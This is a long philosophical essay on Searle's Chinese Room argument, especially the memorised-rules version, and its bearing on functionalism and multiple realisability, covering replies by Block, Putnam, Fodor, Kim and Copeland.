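# Functionalism, Multiple Realisability and Searle's Internalised Chinese Room

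## The Chinese Room and the version in which everything is memorised

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment about whether running a computer program is enough by itself to understand a language. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows rules, written in English, for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he does not know what any of the symbols mean. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules would understand no more Chinese than the man does.

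An obvious reply is that the man is only one part of the set-up, and the whole might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered by changing the story so that the man memorises the rules and the files of symbols, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. He still knows no Chinese, and nothing outside him is left that could understand it. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer works. The dispute matters because the argument, if sound, would refute functionalism, one of the main theories of what a mind is.

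The journal printed 27 commentaries alongside the article. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal, recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that the manuscript had not much impressed him but became the most influential target article the journal had run. After two decades, he had the impression that most people who had written about the argument thought it plainly wrong, including many who agreed with Searle that computers cannot understand.

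### Functionalism, strong AI and intentionality

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a pain, a belief or a desire because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, the activity of certain nerve fibres might have this role. In a Martian, something made of silicon might have it, and then the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different kinds of system. This gave functionalism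 an advantage over the older identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is one type of neural state and so seems to deny minds to any creature whose brain is unlike ours.

Very different machines can also run the same program, so it was natural to think that the causal pattern that makes a mind might be a program. Searle called the boldest form of this idea "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how human beings understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that the computer is a useful tool for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind. In a later passage, which the computer scientist John McCarthy copied into his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), Searle summarised strong AI as the claim that implementing the right sort of program, with the right inputs and outputs,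 is sufficient for having mental states.

Strong AI is narrower than functionalism. A functionalist can think that the causal relations that matter include some that no program specifies, such as those between the word "hamburger" and actual hamburgers. In 1980, Searle wrote as if functionalists too held that only programs matter. Even if the Chinese Room counts against strong AI, a further argument is needed to show that it counts against functionalism in general.

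Searle's own thesis is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality, the feature of certain mental states by which they are about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for lunch is about lunch, but a vague anxiety with no object has no intentionality. The term has nothing special to do with intending.

### Schank's program and the burned hamburger

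Searle's argument targeted the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale on programs that answered questions about stories. People can answer such questions even when the story leaves the answer out. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In a companion story, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and tips generously. Neither story mentions eating, but anyone asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say that he didn't in the first story and did in the second.

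Schank's group had a program called SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) that could answer questions about stories set in restaurants. It relied mainly on a "script", a stored sequence of what normally happens: the customer goes in, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* gives a story that SAM processed, in which John orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. When asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster". It had matched the sentences of the story to steps in the script and filled in the missing steps between them.

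SAM needed extra rules to answer some questions. When the experimenters asked "Did the waiter give John a menu?", it replied that the hostess had given it to him, which is more helpful than just "no". The script listed receiving a menu as a fixed event but left open who hands it over, and SAM had a rule that took the open part to be what the question was about. For "why" questions, it looked up the next goal in the script, so it answered that the hostess gave John a menu "so John could order".

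Searle's hamburger story was a fair example of this work. A set of course slides, *Understanding Connected Text*, reproduces a session in which SAM processed a story about a burnt hamburger that ends with John leaving the restaurant. When asked whether John had paid, SAM printed that he had not, because he was angry that the hamburger was overdone, although the story mentions neither his mood nor the bill.

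Searle added that Schank himself need not hold that such a program literally understands stories, and that the argument did not depend on the program's details. He meant it to apply to any computer simulation of any human mental ability. This generality helps the argument stay relevant, since SAM covered very few subjects.

### The room

Searle's method was to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked on the principles that a theory ascribes to all minds. So he put himself in the place of the computer. (The idea of a person executing a program by hand was not new. Alan Turing had written a chess program for a "paper machine" in the 1940s, and whoever carried out its instructions did not need to know chess.)

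Searle is locked in the room and given a large batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, for connecting its symbols with the first two batches and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules are purely formal, by which he means that he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. They call the English rules "the program".

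The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Retellings often omit this part of the set-up, but it works as a control. Eventually the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he at following them, that from outside his Chinese answers seem as good as his English ones. Yet he knows what the English stories are about, while the Chinese is still only squiggles to him.

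Searle concluded that the program is not sufficient for understanding. He has the right inputs, the right outputs and any program one likes, but he understands no Chinese, and a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks. His second conclusion, about whether programs might still be part of the explanation of human understanding, was weaker. He conceded that he had not shown this to be false, but thought that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

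The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* points out that the example targets both behaviourism and functionalism. Behaviourists hold that being intelligent is just acting intelligently, and the man in the room acts as if he knew Chinese. Functionalists also require that the right inner procedure produce the behaviour, and the man follows whatever procedure they propose.

### What Searle means by understanding

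Searle's argument depends heavily on the word "understand", which critics said was too imprecise to support it, because understanding comes in degrees and kinds and whether to apply the word is sometimes a matter for decision. Searle accepted these points but thought them irrelevant, because the argument needs only clear cases. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese, while his car and his adding machine understood nothing.

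People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. Searle thought we talk this way because we extend our own purposes to our tools, and if Schank's computers understood stories only in that sense, he saw nothing to argue about. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had claimed that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as human beings, and Searle wanted to test that claim. In his view, the computer's understanding is "zero", whereas his own understanding of German is partial.

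Saying that someone understands usually implies both that they have certain mental states and that they have got it right. In a note, Searle further limited his question to whether someone has those states. So neither an expert who misreads a text nor a machine whose answers are all correct is a counterexample to his claims.

### The argument in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* has a compact version, which runs roughly as follows.

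1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first line makes a claim about every system that runs the program, so a single exception refutes it. The second line has to hold for whichever program the defender of strong AI proposes. If Searle had shown only that a man could follow SAM's rules without understanding, the defender could reply that SAM was a poor program and that a better one would produce understanding. This is why Searle insists that he can have any formal program you like and still understand nothing.

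Searle's argument needs only the possibility that a man could run the program without understanding. Strong AI is the claim that running the right program is sufficient for understanding, whatever runs it, and a merely possible exception counts against that claim. It therefore doesn't matter that nobody has carried out the experiment, or that no human being could answer questions at a normal speed this way. Harnad thinks the argument's real strength comes from the claim's generality. If the physical details of whatever runs the program make no difference to its mental states, then all systems running the program have the same mental states, and what is true of the man's is true of the computer's. A defender who objects that a man is the wrong hardware, or too slow, has given up the principle that hardware is irrelevant.

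That seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves a gap between "any system" in the first line and "I" in the second. The argument works only if the thing that fails to understand is also what runs the program. This is not obvious in the original story, because the man relies on a rulebook, a filing system and a great deal of scratch paper, and so does not produce the answers alone.

### The systems reply and Searle's answer

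The systems reply addresses this gap. Searle, who presented his example to people working in AI before publishing it, attributes the reply to Berkeley. According to this reply, Searle is right that the man in the room does not understand the story, but the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes a ledger containing the rules, paper and pencils for his calculations, and "data banks" of Chinese symbols. On this view, it is no more surprising that the man knows no Chinese than that a computer's central processor, taken alone, knows none.

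Searle's answer, usually called internalisation, is to have the man memorise the rules in the ledger and the data banks, and do all the calculations in his head. He now incorporates the entire system and can even work outdoors, without the room. He still understands nothing of the Chinese, and according to Searle neither does the system, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

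Memorising everything changes only the location of the parts. The program and the answers are the same, and the man still doesn't understand Chinese. If the systems reply depended on something outside the man, such as the paper or the ledger, internalisation refutes it. Harnad, who regrets that Searle ever mentioned a room with symbols lying about in it, calls the memorised version decisive. But critics have disputed whether the last step is valid, which infers that a system inside the man must lack understanding because the man lacks it.

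Searle anticipated the objection that the man now contains two largely separate subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. As far as he could tell, the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding was that it had a program and produced the right answers. Whether that is enough was the point in dispute, so he accused the systems reply of begging the question. The same charge can be made against Searle, since he merely asserts that the Chinese subsystem knows only shapes, and his evidence is how things seem to the man.

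Searle also objected that the systems reply has absurd consequences. If an input, an output and some program in between are enough for cognition, then his stomach may qualify, since it too can be described as processing information. McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Searle thought that result was enough to refute any theory that implied it. The objection is less serious than it looks. Defenders of the systems reply can say that a stomach does not run a program for Chinese, or for anything comparable, and that no one need ascribe understanding to every process that somebody could describe as computing. But they must then explain what makes a physical thing run one program and not another.

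### What Searle grants, and what remains in dispute

Searle held that some machines obviously think, since human brains are machines. He allowed that an artificial machine could think too, if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. It might not need neurons, since perhaps Martians have minds that run on a different chemistry, which he considered an empirical question. He also granted that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that brains think and can be described as running any number of programs. But he denied that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He thought it would also need causal powers equal to those by which brains produce minds. He did not identify those powers, beyond comparing the mind to other biological products such as milk, which a computer simulation of lactation would not produce.

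Searle and the functionalists both think that minds depend on what physical systems do, and both allow that things unlike us could have minds. They disagree on only a few questions.

- Who, or what, is supposed to understand? It might be the man, the program, the computer, the whole system or something else again. Even the builders of these programs wavered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the title of a 1978 paper by Schank credits the computer with understanding, and the body of the paper credits SAM.
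- What is being run? A man who recalls a rule and obeys it may or may not be doing what a computer does when it executes one, and may or may not reproduce the pattern of causes that functionalists care about.
- Where does meaning come from? Searle held that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who program and use it. If so, something has to explain why the English words in the man's head are any different.
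- Does the material matter, or only its organisation?
- What counts as evidence? Turing had proposed that a machine which can pass for a human being in written conversation should count as intelligent. Searle set against this the man's own certainty that he does not understand a word, and it is unclear how much that certainty can establish about anything other than the man.

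## What multiple realisability does and does not show

Searle's remark about Martians shows that he did not object to multiple realisability. He denied that running a program could be what minds made of different materials have in common. Functionalists have good reasons to think that a mind need not be made of brain tissue, but they need further premises to support a claim about programs.

### Defining a mental state by its causal role

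A definition of pain by its causes and effects seems to go in a circle. Pain tends to produce anxiety, and part of what makes a state anxiety is that pain tends to produce it. In 1972 the American philosopher David Lewis avoided the circle by defining all the mental states together, with a technique that he took from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the steps. One starts with a psychological theory T, which describes the causal relations that mental states M₁ to Mₙ have to one another, to inputs I₁ to Iₖ (damage to the skin, say) and to outputs O₁ to Oₘ (cries, movements). One then replaces each name of a mental state with a variable, and leaves the words for inputs and outputs alone. The definition of any one of the states is then:

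> x is in state Mⱼ if and only if ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁, …, Fₙ; I₁, …, Iₖ; O₁, …, Oₘ) and x has Fⱼ]

In words, x is in the state if there are properties F₁ to Fₙ that have the causal relations described in T, and x has the one that replaces Mⱼ.

Suppose a tiny theory says that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. To be in pain is then to have a state that is caused by skin damage and that causes both "Ouch" and another state that wrinkles the brow. This definition doesn't use the words "pain" or "worry". Block points out that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording of "Ouch" could satisfy it without being in pain. Functionalists can agree, since nobody believes the tiny theory. They hold that some much richer theory would yield a definition that is satisfied by being in pain and by nothing else. Block doubts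 this and calls it a bold hypothesis.

His other illustration is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It has two internal states, S1 and S2, and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nickel** | No output; go to S2 | Emit a Coke; go to S1 |
| **Dime** | Emit a Coke; stay in S1 | Emit a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

A nickel put into a machine in S1 brings nothing, but a second nickel brings a Coke. The same coin has different effects because the machine has changed state, and S2 in effect keeps a record that the customer has already paid five cents. The table is the theory T for this machine. Applying the definition, a machine is in S1 if and only if there are two properties, F₁ and F₂, such that:

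- when it has F₁, a nickel produces no output and a switch to F₂, while a dime produces a Coke and no switch;
- when it has F₂, a nickel produces a Coke and a switch to F₁, while a dime produces a Coke, a nickel and a switch to F₁;
- the machine has F₁.

To define S2, one changes only the last line, to "the machine has F₂".

This leaves open what F₁ and F₂ are. They might be two positions of a lever or two charges in a circuit. In an introductory essay, *What Is Functionalism?* (2007), Block adds that the parts could be scattered all over the world and communicate by radio. But a machine must have the dispositions in the table. A machine that has only ever received nickels is in S1 only if a dime would have produced a Coke. Block's encyclopedia entry *What is Functionalism?* (1996) makes such counterfactuals part of what it is for a physical state to realise a functional one.

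Functionalists claim that a theory of the same form as the machine's, but vastly more complicated, is true of creatures with minds. None thinks that the machine wants a dime when it is in S1. In the entry's example from language, a functionalist takes understanding the word "momentum" to be a functional state. On one version, this state consists in the word's role in someone's thinking, problem-solving and planning.

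### Why functionalism is not behaviourism

Behaviourists identified mental states with dispositions to respond to stimuli in certain ways. Wanting an ice cream might be a disposition to take one when somebody offers it. Critics pointed out that whether a person has that disposition depends on her other mental states. She must not mistake the ice cream for a tube of axle grease, to use Block's example, or care more about losing weight. Functional definitions include these other mental states, just as the definition of S1 has to mention the state that a nickel leads to.

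In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but are disposed to behave in every respect as if they didn't. Another community could feel no pain but pretend perfectly that it did. Behaviourists have no good way to describe either community, because they do not regard mental states as causes of behaviour. Functionalists do, so they can deny that something understands Chinese even if all its answers are right. Searle complained that the only grounds for crediting the Chinese subsystem with understanding were its program and its right answers. This is a little unfair to functionalists, who treat the answers as evidence of an inner organisation and think that the organisation is what matters.

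Block names two ways a theory of mind can go wrong. It is too liberal if it ascribes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists accuse behaviourists of liberalism and identity theorists of chauvinism.

### Octopuses, aliens and money

The charge of chauvinism comes from Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), first published in 1967 under another title. Putnam asked what it would take to show that pain is a brain state. The state would have to be a physical-chemical one that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in, since octopuses are molluscs and, he thought, certainly feel pain. No creature incapable of pain could be in it. And it would have to be a matter of natural law that any alien capable of pain would be in it too.

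Putnam allowed that evolution might converge on a single physical basis for pain everywhere in the universe, much as octopuses and mammals have evolved eyes with almost identical structures from different kinds of cell. But he considered this an ambitious hypothesis, and identity theorists need the same to be true of every mental state. If hunger alone had a different physical basis in octopuses and in mammals, their theory would be false.

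He also had a positive argument. People judge by an animal's behaviour whether it is hungry or thirsty, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar physical details. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if its behaviour never seemed directed towards drinking. So any animal that counts as thirsty will at least seem to have roughly the right organisation, whatever its nervous system is like.

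The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the case against the identity theory to two premises. The first is that at least some mental kinds have several distinct physical realisations, and the second is that no such kind can be identical to any one of its realisations. It follows validly that some mental kinds are not identical to any specific physical kind. The argument is weakest in its evidence for the first premise. Putnam gave no neurological data about hunger in octopuses. He offered his view as a more plausible empirical hypothesis than its rival, and left psychologists to fill in the details.

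Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. He modelled organisms as probabilistic automata, which are like the drinks machine except that the table gives the probability of each next state and output. An organism capable of pain would need something like an order of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body. Putnam also stipulated that it must not divide into parts that separately have the same kind of organisation, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing in pain. A similar rule for understanding would be awkward for anyone who thinks that Searle's operator, who understands English, contains a second system that understands Chinese.

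Jerry Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. Suppose economists have a law that events of kind S₁ bring about events of kind S₂. Reducing it to physics, in the strict sense that Fodor attacked, requires physical kinds P₁ and P₂ that match S₁ and S₂ respectively by law, and a physical law that P₁ brings about P₂. His example was Gresham's law, roughly that bad money drives good money out of circulation. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each payment is a physical event, subject to the laws of physics. But a physical description that covered every possible payment would be a very long list of alternatives joined by "or", and Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would correspond to any kind in physics.

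Fodor argued against treating the list of a mental state's possible physical realisers as a single, complicated physical kind. He said that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that sunlight or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat. If mental states are like money, which takes many physical forms, every mental event could be a neural event even though no type of mental event matches a type of neural event. Psychologists would then have generalisations to discover that neuroscientists could not state.

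Fodor went further at one point. He thought it increasingly likely that automata without neurons could satisfy the descriptions psychologists use, and he argued that no physical kind could cover these automata because people can build equivalent ones out of practically anything. He remarked that nobody had expected the AI pioneers Newell, Shaw and Simon to be the ones to defeat the unity of science. Fodor assumes here that machines can have psychological states, which Searle disputed six years later, so the passage can't count as evidence against Searle. The argument from money still holds without it.

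### From other materials to programs

If Putnam and Fodor are right that understanding is not a type of brain state, something without a brain like ours might understand Chinese. The conclusion that a computer could do so just by running a program requires two more premises: that the organisation responsible for understanding is computational, so that a program can specify all of it, and that a computer running the program really has that organisation. Multiple realisability does not establish either premise.

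Block uses kidneys as an example of a functional kind, because what makes something a kidney is its role in filtering the blood and keeping certain chemicals in balance. A dialysis machine does some of this work with very different materials, but a computer model of a kidney, however detailed, does not filter blood. Similarly, a program that keeps track of S1 and S2 and responds to the typed word "nickel" would not satisfy the definition of the drinks machine, because the inputs in the table are coins and the outputs are drinks and coins. It would satisfy the definition if it were connected to a coin slot and a dispenser.

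Functionalists can reply that language is different. The inputs and outputs of a written conversation are symbols, and the system in Searle's story takes in and puts out real Chinese characters. To that extent it resembles the connected machine more than the model kidney. This reply is reasonable if only the exchange of symbols matters to understanding them, but that is doubtful. Block restricts functionalism to "narrow" mental states, which depend only on what is within the person. A newly created cell-for-cell duplicate of a man would be functionally equivalent to him, but it would not remember his bar mitzvah, because it never had one. If understanding the word "hamburger" requires past dealings with hamburgers in the way that remembering requires a past, no inner organisation is sufficient for it. Some functionalists respond by counting the objects that a creature sees and handles among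 its inputs and outputs, which saves functionalism but means admitting that a program alone is not enough.

The premise that the relevant organisation is computational is also open to doubt. In his introductory essay, Block says that theorists sometimes assume, without much justification, that mental processes are algorithmic. He cites experiments suggesting that mental images are at least partly analog, in which case the processes operating on them might not be algorithmic in the required sense. A digital computer could perhaps approximate such processes very closely, but anyone who thinks understanding depends on how a system produces its answers can't simply assume that an approximation is enough.

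Searle can therefore accept everything Putnam said about octopuses, since several materials might have the causal powers that he thought a mind needs. He argued, using an example involving water pipes, that copying the pattern of a brain's activity would not supply those powers. Functionalists can at least sketch what the pains of an octopus and a human have in common, whereas Searle did not identify the powers. This advantage makes functionalism the more informative theory, and arguably the better research programme, but it gives no particular reason to think that what the pains have in common is a program.

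### Doubts about multiple realisability

The argument so far assumes that mental states have several physical realisations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, early critics questioned whether the supposed realisations have nothing in common, and more recent critics have questioned whether multiple realisation occurs at all.

A difference in material is not enough to refute the identity theory. Things made of wood, metal and glass can have the same temperature and share a physical property, the average kinetic energy of their molecules, despite their different structures. Block accepts this and says the argument against the identity theory has to be that no interesting physical property is common to all and only the possible realisers. He challenges his readers to think of one for the drinks machine. The challenge is persuasive for a coin mechanism,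 which could be made of nearly anything, but less persuasive for humans and octopuses, since both have nervous systems made of neurons and a neuroscientist may well find further similarities.

Lewis and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim suggested that identity theorists could retreat to the view that pain is one brain state in people and another in dogs. Block objects that this sidesteps the question of what the pains of people and dogs have in common that makes them pains. He thinks Lewis would not really disagree. For Lewis, "pain" picks out whatever state has a certain causal role, much as "the winning number" picks out 37 in one lottery and another number in the next. Pains in people and dogs share that causal role, just as the winning numbers share the fact that they won.

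Kim later used multiple realisability against its supporters in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). One of his well-known examples is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite therefore give no reason to expect the same results from nephrite, and geologists have little use for "jade" as a scientific kind. Kim thought that pain would be in the same position if its realisations differed physically as much as functionalists suppose. Either a mental state has only the causal powers of its physical realisers, which vary as the realisers do, or it has extra powers that the realisers don't account for. Materialists reject the extra powers, so they have to conclude that such states are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a phrase of Kim's that Ron McClamrock quotes in *Emergence Unscathed*.

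McClamrock rejects the argument, and Fodor's example of money suggests one reason to reject it. Money varies physically far more than jade does, yet economists can still generalise about it because their generalisations depend on what people will accept in exchange, not on what coins and notes are made of. Whether mental states resemble money or jade is partly an empirical question. If Kim is right, "understanding" in people and in machines might be two kinds with one name, so that findings about people would be a poor guide to machines. It would not follow that computers understand nothing.

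In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale attacked the empirical premise. Neuroscientists routinely use findings from the brains of monkeys and other animals to understand human brains, and they partly classify brain areas by what the areas do. This would make little sense if the same mental functions had unrelated physical bases in different species. Bechtel and Mundale thought philosophers had compared mental states so coarsely that an octopus and a human both count as "hungry", but brain states so finely that no two brains are alike. Much of the mismatch disappears when both are compared at the same level of detail. Sungsu Kim replied that many similarities between species come from common ancestry, and so do not show whether different structures could perform the same function. Finding out requires looking at abilities that evolved independently. Putnam's octopus is therefore a good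 case, although its eye shows that independent evolution sometimes produces much the same structure.

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that two things count as different realisations only if they do the job in relevantly different ways. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in material, but both work because they are rigid, so they are not different realisations. He doubted that many interesting laws would hold of two realisers that did differ in the properties that explain how they work. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Shapiro and Thomas Polger applied a similarly strict standard to the usual examples and concluded that multiple realisation is much rarer than philosophers had assumed. Defenders can point to brains that recover a lost ability by using other areas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject describes a more radical form of the thesis,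 in which different states of a single nervous system realise the same mental kind at different times. But recovery meets Shapiro and Polger's standard only if the new area works differently from the old one, and it may work in the same way.

These objections weaken Putnam's argument for functionalism, which relied on an empirical conjecture about real animals. They have less force in the dispute with Searle. Nobody doubts that a computer chip and a brain work by different physical mechanisms, but it is doubtful whether they ever share a mental state, and comparing animal brains will not settle that. A functionalist also needs only the claim that minds could be realised in another material, which could be true even if every actual mind turned out to have the same physical basis.

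Putnam himself came to reject functionalism. In 1988 he argued that creatures with quite different programs could have the same belief, just as different hardware can run the same program. If so, a belief is no more identical to a particular computational state than pain is to a particular brain state. Functionalists can answer with a more abstract description that fits all the programs, but they must then explain how abstract it can become before it also fits things without minds.

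### Which kinds of functionalism internalisation attacks

Searle's memorising man is best suited to attacking machine functionalism, the early view that mental states are states in a machine table. If realising the right table for Chinese were enough for understanding, and the man realised that table, there should be understanding somewhere in him. In a note to his introductory essay, Block observes that a thing can satisfy a machine table even if none of its states causes any other, because an outside agent can move it from one state to the next. The operator in the original room looks like such an agent, since the slips of paper do not act on each other. A machine functionalist must still say that the table is satisfied. A functionalist who defines mental states by what they cause could object that the paper has the wrong causal structure, unless the operator counts as part of the system.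 Memorisation removes that objection by making the operator part of the system.

Few functionalists now hold the machine version. Each state in a machine table is a total state of the system, so a person's toothache and her simultaneous belief that it is raining do not appear as separate states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists prefer definitions of Lewis's kind. These functionalists disagree about where the theory T should come from.

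Analytic functionalists take the causal roles that define mental states from common sense. Everyone knows that a person who understands a warning will normally come to believe that there is danger, and will leave if she wants to live. If someone hands Searle's man a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire, he will work out a suitable written reply and stay where he is. An analytic functionalist can therefore agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, because the Chinese symbols have no connection with the rest of his beliefs, desires and actions. His failure to understand is therefore not a counterexample to analytic functionalism. The Chinese-answering system is a harder case, because some of its states may interact with one another much as beliefs do, but it can produce only more symbols.

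Psychofunctionalists take T from scientific psychology. They can require that a system interpret sentences and retrieve memories as people do, which would probably exclude SAM. This protects them less than it seems to, because Searle allowed his opponents any program they liked. If the best psychological theory of understanding describes a program, the man can memorise that program. If the theory also includes analog processes or perceptual contact with the world, memorising rules won't provide them, and the example no longer applies.

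Lewis and D. M. Armstrong held that pain is the state that occupies the causal role, while Putnam and Fodor held that it is the property of having some state in that role. The difference matters little here, because on both views anything with a state in the right role is in pain. A man who had a state in the role of understanding Chinese but did not understand the language would refute both views. The man who memorises Searle's program is such a case only if the state belongs to him, and not just to a system in his head.

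## Whether the system must lack what the operator lacks

Searle inferred that the system understands no Chinese from the fact that the man who has memorised it understands none, since the system is now "just a part of him". Written out in steps, the inference looks like this:

1. The operator has memorised the program and carries out every step of it in his head.
2. The operator does not understand Chinese.
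3. The Chinese-answering system bears a certain relation to the operator.
4. Anything that bears this relation to a person who does not understand Chinese does not understand Chinese either.
5. Therefore the Chinese-answering system does not understand Chinese.

Most critics grant lines 1 and 2, so the dispute is about the relation between the man and the system. Searle's remark that the man "incorporates the entire system" suggests that the man has become the system, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his answer. The words "just a part of him" suggest that the system is something smaller inside the man. The identity reading and the part reading can't both be right, because nothing is smaller than itself, and they have problems at different lines.

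### Has the operator become the system?

On the identity reading, line 4 is beyond dispute, because if the man and the system are one thing, whatever is true of the man is true of the system (Leibniz's law). The difficulty is line 3. Searle points out that everything in the system is in the man, but identity also requires everything in the man to be in the system, and much of him is not, such as his taste in music and his limbs.

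Leibniz's law also provides a test, since the man and the system are two things if he has even one property that it lacks. Suppose he is forty and finished memorising the rules last week. The system in his head is then only a week old. He remembers his first day at school, but no rule in the program uses that memory, so losing it would not change the Chinese answers. (Claiming that the system has memories of its own would beg the question against Searle.) A blow to the head that erased the rules would destroy the system but leave the man much as he was before he learned them. If he taught a colleague the rules and the current state of the calculation before he died, the conversation could continue without him.

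These differences may be less real than they look. Someone who took up the piano last week is a pianist, but there is no separate, week-old pianist in addition to him. Perhaps "the system" is like "the pianist", a description of the man that applies while he runs the program. Saying that the system is a week old would then mean only that he has been running the program for a week.

This answer is fair, but it fits the original room badly. The system there included the ledger and the paper, so it was not the man, however we describe him. Suppose he memorises the last page halfway through a conversation and throws the ledger away, and the people outside notice nothing. If one system produces the whole conversation, it was distinct from the man at the start, and losing the ledger can't have made them identical. If a new system takes over when the ledger goes, Searle may say that the new system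 is the man. He can add Harnad's point that strong AI allows no mental difference between two systems running the same program. But defenders of the systems reply will say that this is not the system they meant, since they never claimed that the man would understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Block both deny that memorising everything turns the operator into the system.

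### The part reading and Copeland's reply

The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the part reading its most careful treatment in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*. He begins with the original room, where the man is part of the system. Searle argues that because no amount of symbol manipulation enables the man to understand Chinese, it doesn't enable the system to understand Chinese either. This doesn't follow, since a cleaner may never have sold pyjamas to Korea even though the company he works for has. Block makes the same argument with uranium and North Korea, in a passage that Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reproduces.

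In a later version of the comparison, the man has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation may have some. Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objects that the law creates organisations to own things on behalf of individuals, and that nothing similar is true of the room. He is right, but the comparison only has to show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion.

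Searle later offered a variant in which the inference looks even worse. He imagined a gym full of people who speak only English, acting as the units in an artificial neural network. In Copeland's more detailed description, the players hand each other green tokens for excitatory connections and red ones for inhibitory connections, with more tokens for stronger connections. No player learns Chinese by doing this, but that is little evidence about whether the whole gym understands it. Searle must also infer that if the gym doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the network it simulates. Copeland finds this odd in a philosopher who insists that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. If a simulation can lack what the real thing has, the gym's failure to understand would not show that the network fails too.

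Internalisation is an attempt to repair the original inference by putting the system inside the man. Causey, in *A Critique of Pure Computation*, sets out the revised argument as Copeland gave it in a 2002 essay. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. The system is part of the operator.
2. If the operator does not understand the Chinese story, no part of him understands it.
3. The operator's symbol manipulation does not enable him to understand the story.
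4. Therefore it does not enable the system to understand the story.

Copeland accepts that this argument is valid but rejects its second premise. He calls the premise's general form the Part-Of principle, which says that if x does not φ, then no part of x φs, for any verb φ. The unrestricted principle is false, since a grown man does not weigh less than two kilos but his liver does. Searle could restrict it to activities that take some intelligence, so Copeland looks for counterexamples among those.

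In one thought experiment, AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without damaging any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man watches the formulas appear on a screen but can't understand or prove them, even though a part of him can prove them. Damper reports a version from Copeland's 1993 book in which the imprinted tissue solves tensor equations. The 2002 essay gives a more everyday example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, modules in the brain solve tensor equations when someone catches a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper.

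The cricket example is more realistic but less convincing. A fielder might catch the ball by running so that it always seems to rise at a steady rate. An equation would then describe what he does without anything in him solving it. The kidnapping example doesn't have this weakness, because the imprinted tissue does produce proofs. Damper thinks the scenario wildly implausible, and it is, but Searle can hardly object to that, since his own argument relies on a man who memorises a program for the whole of Chinese conversation.

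Searle might reply that the kidnapped man can now prove theorems, since a part of him can. Copeland answers that the man would sincerely deny it. If we dismiss his denial, we must also dismiss the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle's argument depends on accepting that denial. Copeland calls this reliance on the operator's word the Incorrigibility Thesis and notes that Searle doesn't defend it either. Larry Hauser rejects the thesis. According to a review by William Rapaport, Hauser argues that a person can understand even if it seems to him that he doesn't.

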